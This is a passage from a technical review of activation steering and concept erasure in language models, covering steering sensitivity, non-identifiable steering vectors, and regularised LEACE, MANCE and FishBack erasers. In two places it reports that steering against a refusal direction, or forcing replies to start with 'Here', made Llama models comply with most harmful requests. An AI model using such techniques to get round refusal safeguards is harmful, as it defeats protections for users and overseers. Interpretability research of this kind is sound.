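A sensitivity score takes less compute than G. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) adds a random vector to the activation, measures how far the logits move, divides by the vector's length, and averages over ten such vectors, each 1% as long as the activation. Billa then compares this score with how much difference-of-means steering raises the target token's probability across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

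Steering worked better at the layers with lower scores. The rank correlation between the score and the steering effect was negative for all five kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Correlation between sensitivity and steering effect |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.99 |
| Analogies | −0.92 |
| Sequences | −0.83 |
| Word transformations | −0.74 |
| Geography | −0.73 |

Billa interprets a high score as a sign of an unstable representation, in which a steering vector has unpredictable effects. But depth could explain the correlation instead, because steering tended to work better at later layers, where the score tended to be lower. For arithmetic prompts, the score fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at the last layer. Billa controls for depth only when testing a different predictor, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation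 and checks whether the correct token ranks first. The logit lens kept a correlation of 0.51 after this control, but it is unclear whether the sensitivity score would also remain correlated.

The score could fall with depth just because of how it measures edits. It is the response per unit of edit length, but normalisation divides an edit by the size of the activation. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so an edit of fixed length changes the stream's direction less at later layers. The score can therefore fall even if the response to an edit of fixed relative size stays the same.

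For small edits, the average squared response to a random direction equals the sum of the squared gains divided by the number of coordinates. The score approximates the square root of this average, so it doesn't measure the condition number or the response in the particular direction someone wants to steer in. Two layers with gains of (10, 0) and (7.07, 7.07) would have the same average squared response, although κ is infinite for the first and 1 for the second. The score also counts changes that don't affect behaviour, such as adding the same number to every logit, which leaves every probability unchanged. G correctly gives such a change a value of zero.

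Billa also used measured features to group the prompts on which steering failed. Only 10–27% of failures fell into a group with high sensitivity. The largest group contained 30–90% of failures. In this group, the activation pointed away from the concept direction, which Billa attributes to a gap in the model's knowledge.

The length of the steering vector predicted side effects better than gain did. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, length had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the KL divergence that steering caused on unrelated prompts. Lengths ranged from about 2 to 150, so differences in length could easily outweigh differences in gain.

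### How the output responds to stronger steering

According to the quadratic formula, doubling the size of an edit quadruples the KL. Under strong steering, the KL deviates from this formula even if every logit changes in exact proportion to the steering strength, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse this in a simplified model with no layers between the edit and the unembedding matrix. Adding αv to the activation raises the logit of token y by αs_y, where s_y = w_yᵀv. The new probability is proportional to p(y)exp(αs_y), and its rate of change is

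dp(y)/dα = p(y)(s_y − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of s over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own s_y is above this average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. The average keeps rising with α, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with larger s. So most tokens rise to a peak and then fall. Only the tokens with the largest s rise throughout, and only those with the smallest s fall throughout.

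For example, suppose three tokens have s = 0, 1 and 2, with initial probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The table compares the exact KL with the quadratic estimate.

| Strength α | Token with s = 0 | Token with s = 1 | Token with s = 2 | Exact KL | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
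| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 3.13 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 6.76 | 2.12 |

The middle token's probability peaks at a strength α of about 2.25. The quadratic estimate is too low because the model starts out confident and responds weakly at first. Once the probabilities are more evenly spread, the same increase in α changes them more. Above about 29 in this example, the estimate is too high because the exact KL grows only in proportion to α.

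Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of tokens in the target concept peak at higher strengths than those of other tokens. So there can be a useful range of strengths where the target tokens are still becoming more likely while the others have started to become less likely. Each peak's position depends on the context, so the best strength can vary from prompt to prompt. The proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept and that the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly. They also report experiments on eleven language models that support the predictions.

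In a full transformer, normalisation also limits the response. If an activation has length 100 and a perpendicular steering vector has length 10, a multiplier of 1 turns the activation by 5.7 degrees, a multiplier of 10 by 45 degrees, and a multiplier of 100 by 84 degrees. As the multiplier grows further, the normalised activation approaches the direction of the steering vector and loses the information it carried about the text. This loss may contribute to the breakdown Billa observed when subtracting a refusal direction at layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At a strength of 0.5, the model complied with requests it had refused before, and at strengths of 2 and above, its replies degenerated into repetition.

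## Different steering vectors with the same measured effect

Two steering vectors can point in quite different directions and still do equally well on every test of behaviour. This is a failure of uniqueness, Hadamard's second condition. Unlike instability, it would remain even with more precise measurements. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that it is unavoidable because changes along most directions in activation space do not affect the later layers' output.

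### The argument from the null space

For a small edit, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the edited layer to the logits. Suppose a nonzero vector n satisfies Jn = 0. Then

J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

for every number β, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v. A researcher who observes only the output cannot tell which of them the model itself uses to represent politeness, for example. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space.

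Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, so that J exists, and that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations. They also assume that J has rank at least one, meaning that some edit changes the output. These assumptions don't guarantee a nonzero n, which exists only if the rank of J is lower than d, the number of activation coordinates. To support this further condition, Venkatesh and Kurapath claim that overparameterised models often have Jacobians of low effective rank.

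Their definition of equivalence also requires two vectors to produce the same output on every prompt. J changes from prompt to prompt, so n would have to lie in the null space of every J. If J had rank 57 on each prompt, and different prompts had unrelated sensitive directions, 72 prompts would be enough to leave no shared null direction in a 4,096-dimensional space.

### Exactly null and nearly null directions

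J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every activation coordinate. Venkatesh and Kurapath give figures of about 50,000 rows and 2,000–8,000 columns. A matrix with more columns than rows always sends some nonzero vector to zero, but J has more rows than columns, so it need not. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank of J could be as high as d, the number of columns.

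The layers in between do not necessarily add null directions either. Wang and colleagues prove that a direction is null at one layer exactly when that layer's Jacobian maps it to a null direction of the next, so both layers have the same number of null dimensions if the Jacobian is invertible. Because residual connections carry an edit past the normalisation inside each layer, only the final normalisation step creates null directions, and it creates just one or two in a space of thousands of dimensions.

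In LayerNorm models such as GPT-2, steering with the all-ones vector has no effect on any prompt, at any strength. Each normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate changes no block's input and no logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion is therefore trivially true of these models. This argument does not apply to the Llama and Qwen models in their experiments, which use RMSNorm and so do not subtract the mean.

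Their estimate of the null space is inconclusive because it measures where activations vary, not which edits leave the later layers' output unchanged. They list this gap among their limitations. They computed the covariance of activations from 200 prompts and counted the singular values above 0.01, finding 57–63 in Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions. With one activation per prompt, this covariance has rank at most 199 in any model, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have counted as null whatever the later layers did.

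### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer. For each of five traits, they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 prompt pairs. They then steered the models on 100 new prompts, once with v alone and once with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it, and compared the replies. Pre-trained classifiers scored the replies for the trait.

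They used Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. With 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was never above about 0.25.

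These comparisons all set one steered model against another, so d would also be small if steering barely changed the scores. In a test across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but more noise tends to make d smaller because it increases the standard deviation.

The logits are a stricter test. The table shows how far v moved them, and how much further they moved when Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector n of the same length.

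| Trait | Llama: shift from v | Llama: further shift from n | Qwen: shift from v | Qwen: further shift from n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

The further shift was 54–105% of the shift from v, whereas for small edits it would be close to zero if n were in the null space.

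Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the further shift with the effect of replacing v by a random vector r of the same length. The further shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times as large, and they conclude that perpendicular additions disturb the output less than random directions do. But replacing v by r changes the activation by r − v, which is √2 times as long as n if r and v are perpendicular. If J had the same gain in every direction, the ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were close to that, between 0.67 and 0.73.

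The trait scores can stay nearly constant for a simpler reason. The expected score over a fixed set of prompts is a scalar, so its first-order response to v is sᵀv, where s is its gradient. Adding any vector perpendicular to s leaves this response unchanged, and such vectors form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. Even if a researcher measures all five traits, there is a subspace of at least 4,091 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions in which vectors have no first-order effect on any of them. This holds even if J has full rank. A random vector in the full 4,096-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s. Perpendicular vectors can also have equal effects. For example, 100 mutually perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with s.

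### What remains if the directions are nearly null

The number of nearly null directions can grow even when the number of exactly null directions does not. Wang and colleagues show that each eigenvalue of the metric G at one layer is at most the corresponding eigenvalue at the next layer times the square of the layer's largest gain. Layers that shrink edits can therefore push more eigenvalues below any fixed threshold. The measured spectra of G suggest that nearly null directions are common.

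Suppose n now has length one and a small gain g instead of zero. The outputs for v and v + βn then differ by βg, so a test that detects differences of at least ε can distinguish the two vectors only if β is at least ε/g. With g = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 10. If v also has length one and is perpendicular to n, the test cannot distinguish it from vectors up to about ten times as long and 84 degrees away. A test ten times as precise lowers the threshold to 1 and the angle to 45 degrees. If g were exactly zero, a more precise test would not help.

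For nearly null directions, v is therefore unique in principle, but recovering it from its effects is ill-conditioned because it requires dividing by g. Venkatesh and Kurapath are still right to warn that success at steering doesn't show that a vector is the model's own direction for a concept. Their stronger claim, that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, does not follow. Choosing among vectors that look equivalent requires another criterion, such as minimum length or a ridge penalty. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper, also discusses assumptions of statistical independence and sparsity.

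### Equivalent in testing, different in use

A component with no effect on the test prompts can have one elsewhere because the Jacobian changes with the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output is

y = h₁ + 2 max(0, h₂ − 4)

The test prompts all have the activation (0, 0), where the Jacobian is (1, 0). Another prompt has the activation (0, 5), where the Jacobian is (1, 2). The table shows how much two steering vectors raise y.

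| Activation | Multiplier | v = (1, 0) | v′ = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), test prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), test prompt | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 5), new prompt | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| (0, 5), new prompt | 2 | 2 | 14 |

At a multiplier of 1, the vectors have exactly the same effect on the test prompts, but v′ has seven times the effect on the new prompt. The second row shows that vectors equivalent at one strength can differ at another, even on the same prompt. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that null directions of G may have higher-order effects, which the quadratic formula does not rule out.

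Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such effects dormant behavioural changes. They define the null space relative to a set of inputs, as the vectors that can be added without changing the output for any input in the set. Adding inputs to the set can shrink the null space but never enlarge it. In their small example network, an edit produces class A, as intended, when a context variable is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the edited network outputs class C, which the unedited network outputs only when the variable exceeds 1.25. They note that detecting every dormant change would require testing all possible contexts, which is infeasible.

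Two vectors can also be equivalent for steering but not for erasure. If the output is h₁, adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) has the same effect. Projecting out (1, 0) makes the output zero, whereas projecting out (1, 1) makes it (h₁ − h₂)/2. The null component matters in erasure because the direction determines how much is subtracted from the activation as well as which way the activation moves. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem in activation patching, which replaces part of one prompt's activation with the same part from another. Activations may vary between prompts along one direction that has no effect on the output, and hardly vary along another that could affect it. Patching along either direction alone does almost nothing, but patching along their sum can change the output because the difference along the first direction also moves the activation along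 the second.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how readily interventions use computations that are inactive on ordinary prompts. They planted pathways in four language models and ensured that these pathways never fired on the benchmark prompts. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". When Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find a direction that switched the pronoun, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from the planted pathways, as long as those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

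In unmodified models, standard interventions seldom relied on out-of-range neurons. These neurons supplied more than a typical decision margin in at most 0.8% of successes overall, and in at most 0.2% of those from adding a difference of means. However, the check caught only 80–94% of planted cases in which individual neurons were out of range, and at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. A low rate on these prompts also does not rule out dormant effects on other prompts.

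### Steered activations that no prompt produces

A model with a finite vocabulary and context window has finitely many possible prompts, so the activations they produce at a given layer are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a vector to one of these points lands exactly on another with probability zero.

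Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with volume zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights for which the distance is positive. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, the two activations therefore match with probability zero. The proof relies on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) for the result that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and for the extension to models after a finite number of training steps.

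The theorem covers random steering vectors and differences of means. If someone chooses a vector to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU. For differences of means, it also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a contrast set. Chat templates violate this last assumption because they begin every prompt with the same tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof needs only one set of weights without a match, but the published construction doesn't cover this case. The theorem also doesn't cover quantised models, whose numbers have limited precision.

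Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and looks for one that reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations but found no match for the first token of any steered prompt. When they instead took the token with the nearest activation at each position, they usually got the original prompt back. Steering had moved the activations away from those that natural prompts produce, but usually not close to those of a different prompt.

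An edit can have a predictable effect even if no prompt can produce the resulting activation. Almost any perturbation gives such an unreachable activation, including one too small to affect the output noticeably. In a LayerNorm model, adding the same number to every coordinate almost always does so, yet the output stays exactly the same. The theorem is about which activations prompts can produce, but the size of an edit's effect depends on how the model maps activations to outputs. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation.

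A prompt may also cause the same behaviour through different activations. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complied with 98% of harmful requests when steered against refusal and 96% when forced to begin its reply with "Here", compared with 16% without either. But in a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist perturbations of its activations, steering still succeeded on 91% of requests, while the "Here" method never worked.

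## Regularising a concept eraser

When the covariance is nearly singular, LEACE is unstable because whitening divides by very small standard deviations. Regularisation limits that division. In most inverse problems, it also makes the solution fit the data less well. LEACE is unusual because the ridge-regularised eraser still satisfies the main constraint, which is that the estimated cross-covariance becomes exactly zero. Truncation, another standard remedy, can violate that constraint.

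### Ridge, truncation and shrinkage

Let A be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues λ, such as a covariance matrix. Solving Ax = b divides the component of b along each eigenvector by λ. Ridge regularisation solves (A + αI)x = b, which divides by λ + α. Each component of the solution is therefore the unregularised component multiplied by

λ / (λ + α)

The factor is 0.99 when λ is 100 times α, 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.01 when λ is a hundredth of α. The proof, which *Echo* (2026) gives for a language model's memory, is that A + αI has the same eigenvectors as A and eigenvalues larger by α. For the same reason, the condition number falls to

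κ = (λmax + α) / (λmin + α)

In a least-squares fit with a matrix J, the eigenvalues are squared gains σ², and the factor becomes σ²/(σ² + α).

Truncation multiplies a component by 1 if λ is above a cutoff and by 0 otherwise. *Dirac-Frenkel dynamics with inertia for nonlinearly parametrized solutions of evolution problems* (Raviola and Peherstorfer, 2026) describes truncation as a more abrupt version of ridge. The table shows both methods applied to the background example, where A = diag(1, 0.001) and the measured b is (1, 0.001).

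| Method | Solution | Error if the true x is (1, 0) | Error if the true x is (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge, α = 0.01 | (0.99, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Truncation below 0.01 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Ridge regularisation lowers the condition number κ from 1,000 to 92. This helps if the second entry of b is noise but hurts if it is real signal, and which of these is true cannot be determined from b alone.

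Shrinkage replaces an estimated covariance S by

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI

where m is the average variance and ρ is between 0 and 1. As *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) notes, this keeps the eigenvectors and changes only the eigenvalues, which move towards their average. Tello Ayala and colleagues use the fact that the result is proportional to S + αI, with α = ρm/(1 − ρ). Multiplying the covariance by a constant doesn't change LEACE, so shrinkage and ridge produce the same family of erasers.

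Shrinkage methods differ in how they choose ρ. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the value that minimises the expected squared error of the whole matrix. Oracle Approximating Shrinkage (OAS) does the same for normally distributed data, using

ρ = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + tr(S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(S²) − tr(S)²/d)]

with an upper limit of 1. Here d is the number of coordinates and n is one less than the number of examples. The last bracket is the sum of the squared deviations of the eigenvalues from their average, so ρ is large when the eigenvalues are similar or the sample is small.

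Both methods can regularise too little when one direction dominates. Suppose one of 1,024 directions holds half the total variance and the others share the rest equally, so the true κ is about 1,000. With 1,000 examples, at least 25 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and OAS sets ρ to about 0.005. This raises those variances to only a hundredth of their true value, so κ is still about 100,000. The largest variance dominates the squared error, so the formula gives little weight to the small variances that whitening magnifies. Nonlinear shrinkage adjusts each eigenvalue separately and can avoid this.

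### Why ridge keeps the guard

Suppose we replace Σ by Σ + αI throughout LEACE and leave the cross-covariance C unchanged. The whitening matrix becomes W = (Σ + αI)^(−1/2), and Π now projects onto the columns of the new WC. Projecting WC onto its own columns leaves it unchanged, so

PC = C − W⁻¹ΠWC = C − W⁻¹WC = 0

The fitting data therefore remain linearly guarded for every α. As in the two-class formula, any other positive definite matrix would also work, so the proof also covers nonlinear shrinkage and imposing a minimum eigenvalue, provided every adjusted eigenvalue is positive.

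Ridge changes which of the guarding maps LEACE selects. The regularised eraser minimises

mean squared edit + α × (sum of the squared entries of P − I)

With two classes, the second sum is the square of the edit's largest gain. So α sets how much extra editing of ordinary activations is acceptable in return for smaller edits to unusual ones. Adding independent noise of variance α to every coordinate of the fitting data would have the same effect on average.

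The two-class eraser measures each activation along the direction (Σ + αI)⁻¹a, where a is the cross-covariance. As α grows, this direction approaches that of a, and the eraser approaches an orthogonal projection. In a related result, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, then projecting out the steering vector, a common way to suppress a concept, is identical to LEACE.

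In the running example, X₂ = 10X₁ + Z and the concept is Z. The regularised eraser replaces x₂ with 10x₁/(1 + α).

| α | κ of Σ + αI | New value of x₂ | Mean squared edit | Distance the unusual input (1, 0) moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,400 | 10x₁ | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 930 | 9.1x₁ | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 102 | 5x₁ | 26 | 5 |
| 9 | 12 | x₁ | 82 | 1 |
| α → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

An α of 0.1 reduces κ by a factor of 11 but hardly changes the eraser, so a lower κ alone doesn't show that unusual inputs are safe. An α of 1 is a compromise that keeps the mean squared edit at or below 26 if the slope changes from 10 to any value between 0 and 10 in new text. At either extreme of α, the mean squared edit can reach 101.

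Ridge does not reduce the leakage caused by a small sample. Erasers with different values of α all remove the same estimated direction, so a linear classifier with enough training data can recover the same amount of the concept whichever α is used. The same holds when comparing LEACE with SPLINCE.

Ridge also does not help when C is invertible, because exact erasure still removes everything. In the image experiment by Tello Ayala and colleagues, a linear predictor recovered essentially none of the variance of factor A after regularised LEACE.

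### What truncation leaves behind

As in the earlier example of a variance cutoff, truncated whitening can leave part of a concept in place. If the columns of V are the eigenvectors it keeps, then

PC = C − VVᵀC

which is the part of the cross-covariance that lies in the discarded directions.

This can defeat the purpose of the edit. One common rule keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the total, as *Accelerated Bayesian calibration and uncertainty quantification of RANS turbulence model parameters* (2025) does in a study of wind. In the running example, the first principal axis holds 99.99% of the variance, so this rule discards the second. The eraser then removes everything along the first axis. What remains is the value along the second, which is about

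0.01X₁ − 0.10Z

The sign of this number always reveals Z. The edit has a mean squared size of 102, compared with 1 for exact LEACE, and removes almost everything except the concept. Also setting the discarded directions to zero would restore guardedness, but in this example it would leave nothing.

Calvetti, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight inversion by orthogonal projections*, face a similar choice when they project unwanted signals out of X-ray measurements. They remove the fewest directions needed to bring the expected size of the leftover signal below that of the noise. That rule is unsafe for erasure because it compares totals over all the remaining coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates of unit-variance noise, it could accept a leftover signal with a total variance of 900, which a classifier could easily read if it all lay in one direction.

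Ridge can also leave a concept in place if the eraser only removes associations above a threshold, as the method by Tello Ayala and colleagues does. In their four-factor example, factor A has a correlation of 0.7 with the expert's version. Adding a ridge of 1 to both covariances halves this to 0.35, so an eraser with a threshold of 0.4 would no longer remove A. They use a larger ridge when training on small batches than in the final fit on all the data, so they advise choosing the threshold from the correlations in the final fit.

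### Choosing α

The discrepancy principle picks the largest α for which the residual, Ax − b, is no larger than the estimated error in b. In the background example, with an error of 0.001, this gives an α of about 0.0009 and reduces the false second entry from 1 to 0.53. The L-curve method plots the size of the solution against the size of the residual on logarithmic axes and picks the α at the corner of the curve. It doesn't use the size of the error, so by Bakushinsky's veto it can't guarantee a stable solution. Another option is to test several values of α on held-out data.

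For an eraser, the obvious residual is the cross-covariance left after the edit, but this is zero for every α. The mean squared edit on the fitting data is no help either, because it is always smallest at α = 0. On new data it can be much larger. Two-class LEACE is a regression in disguise: it predicts the activation's component along a from the other coordinates and subtracts the prediction error. By the standard formula for regression with normally distributed data, if a is known, the mean squared edit on new data is about

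1 + (d − 1)/(n − d − 1)

times the smallest possible value, where n is now the number of examples. With 1,024 coordinates and 1,100 examples, that is nearly 15 times the minimum, while the edit on the fitting data appears to be only 7% of it. With 4,000 examples the figures are 1.34 times and 74%. The mean squared edit on held-out examples is therefore a sensible criterion for choosing α. If the held-out text resembles the fitting text, though, it won't show how the eraser behaves on text with different correlations.

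Held-out leakage is a poor criterion for choosing α because α does not change what a linear classifier can ultimately recover. If leakage is measured by AUROC, there is a further problem, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, because a linear score can still be informative when the class means are equal. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, both means are 0, but reversing the sign of the score gives an AUROC of 0.67.

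The best α usually falls as the sample grows. *Regularized Generalized Covariance (RGCov) Estimator* (2025), an econometrics paper, notes that even with unlimited data, a fixed ridge leaves an estimator less precise than it could be, and that reducing the ridge appropriately fixes this.

Researchers can also improve the covariance estimate itself. Estimating Σ doesn't require labels, so they can use far more text for it than for C, and the proof above guarantees the guard whichever positive definite matrix they use. If they have a label for every activation they want to edit, they can avoid Σ altogether. *LEACE* calls this version Oracle LEACE. With two classes it subtracts

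(z − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where z is 1 for activations with the attribute and 0 for the rest, and p is the fraction with the attribute. In the running example this moves every activation by exactly 1, including (1, 0). It suits the analysis of a labelled dataset better than a deployed model, which usually has no labels.

### Shrinkage in whitened probes

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* tests nonlinear shrinkage on linear classifiers rather than erasers. In its tasks, an irrelevant attribute predicts the label in the training data. In Waterbirds, waterbirds usually appear in front of water. The researchers fitted classifiers to raw activations, standardised activations (each coordinate scaled to unit variance) and whitened activations. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and attribute.

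On Waterbirds, whitening with shrinkage raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over raw activations and 23.6 points over standardisation. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the irrelevant attribute is gender. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was not significant.

Most of this gain came from whitening itself. Shrinkage had better average results than plain whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the differences were not significant. It made almost no difference on MultiNLI, which has 206,175 training examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 examples for 2,048 coordinates, so even its plain covariance estimate is far from singular.

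Shrinkage matters more when the number of coordinates is close to the number of examples. In a synthetic test with 1,000 examples, plain whitening performed poorly when there were also 1,000 noise coordinates. The paper proves that, with more noise coordinates than examples, the squared length of the classifier's weights on the noise is proportional to

ψ / (ψ − 1)

for large samples, where ψ is the number of noise coordinates per example. This is 2 when ψ = 2, 6 when ψ = 1.2, and 101 when ψ = 1.01. The formula for LEACE's edit on new data has a similar peak, since its denominator approaches zero as n falls towards d.

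The paper also identifies a drawback of ridge. Penalising a classifier's weights in the original coordinates shrinks the weights on low-variance directions most, so the classifier relies more on high-variance directions, which may be misleading. A large α has a similar effect on the direction along which an eraser measures the activation.

### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

Exact LEACE does not depend on the choice of coordinates because the same edit is smallest under every inner product. Ridge and shrinkage lose this property because they use the identity matrix, which gives equal weight to one unit of every coordinate.

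Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, face the same trade-off when comparing activations from different models. They prove that a similarity score based on the inverse covariance does not change under any invertible affine map. However, they use shrinkage with ρ = 0.15, which they say can slightly break this invariance but makes the score more robust.

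Changing a feature's units can have a large effect on a regularised eraser. In the running example, ρ = 0.15 corresponds to α = 9, so the eraser replaces x₂ with x₁ and the mean squared edit is 82. If we record x₁ in units a tenth as large, its values become 10 and −10. The activations contain the same information, but with the same ρ the eraser now replaces x₂ with about 8.5 times the original x₁, and the mean squared edit is only 3.3.

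The objection matters less within one layer of one model, where the coordinates are fixed and held-out data can guide the choice of α. But a value of α that works in one layer may be far too strong or too weak in another. One solution is to shrink towards a covariance estimated from a larger set of texts instead of the identity. Both matrices then change in the same way when the units change, so the eraser's effect stays the same. This works only if the larger set gives a reliable estimate in the low-variance directions.

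### Keeping each edit close to natural activations

Ridge limits the gain of a single linear map. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, instead limit how far each activation moves. They propose that natural activations lie near a curved surface with relatively few dimensions, called a manifold, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts. Their method also targets nonlinear classifiers, which LEACE doesn't guard against. It repeats the following steps:

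1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current activations. To save time, this happens only every eighth round.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Compute the gradient of the network's prediction, keep only the part along those directions, and multiply each component by the neighbours' spread in that direction.
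4. Move the activation along the resulting direction, by at most a fixed fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE multiplies by the spread of the data, whereas whitening divides by it, so directions in which the data varies little contribute little to the edit. MANCE also limits how far each round can move an activation, which protects unusual inputs from large edits in any one round. Adding such a limit to LEACE would generally break its guarantee of linear guardedness, because the proof requires the same linear map for every activation.

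Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models and three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear classifier minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They set a limit on how much accuracy could be lost on a control task, such as predicting profession after erasing gender. The table gives the average leakage in percentage points over the settings that stayed within this limit, with the number of those settings, out of 39, in brackets.

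| Method | Budget of 1 point | Budget of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold limits | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

MANCE++ starts with LEACE and a projection that reduces the difference between the classes' covariances. The figures for MANCE are probably somewhat optimistic, because Avitan and colleagues used the same test data to choose the best round for each budget and to report the results.

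They credit the manifold constraint for the difference between the last two rows, but the version in the last row drops both the restriction on directions and the separate limit for each activation. That version subtracts 29.31 times the activation's component along the gradient, which turns a component of 1 into −28.31. MANCE++ uses multipliers that large only when the component is small enough for the edit to stay within the distance limit. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from oversized steps. Testing a version with the same step lengths as MANCE++ but no restriction on direction would separate the two explanations.

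MANCE took about eight minutes to erase gender on one Nvidia B200 processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. Avitan and colleagues expect MANCE's estimate of the manifold to be worse where natural activations are sparse or the manifold curves sharply. Unusual inputs often lie in sparse regions, so the distance limit may protect them better than the choice of direction does.

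## Regularising a steering direction

A steering edit should change one concept without changing the rest of the output. The pullback Fisher metric G measures how much a small edit changes the next-token distribution. FishBack, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses G to look for the edit that changes this distribution least among those with the same effect on the concept. Finding that edit requires inverting G, which is severely ill-conditioned.

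### The edit that moves the output least

Let β be the direction along which the final activation represents the concept. For a verb ending, it is the average difference between word pairs such as "run" and "runs". A small edit δ at an earlier layer changes the final activation by Jδ, and so changes the concept score by βᵀJδ. This equals qᵀδ, where

q = Jᵀβ

is the gradient of the score at the edited layer. The problem is to minimise ½δᵀGδ while keeping qᵀδ equal to a chosen amount ρ.

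At the minimum, no small change to δ that preserves qᵀδ can lower the KL. The gradient of the KL, which is Gδ, must therefore be parallel to q. This makes δ a multiple of G⁻¹q, and the constraint fixes the multiple:

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose G = diag(1, 100), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. A step along q is (0.5, 0.5), with a KL of 12.6. The formula gives (0.99, 0.0099), which has the same effect on the concept and a KL of 0.495. The KL is lower because this step is mostly along the first coordinate, to which the output is less sensitive.

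The saving depends on q as well as on G. If q lies along an eigenvector of G, the step along q is already the best one. At the other extreme, the step along q can cost up to

(κ + 1)² / (4κ)

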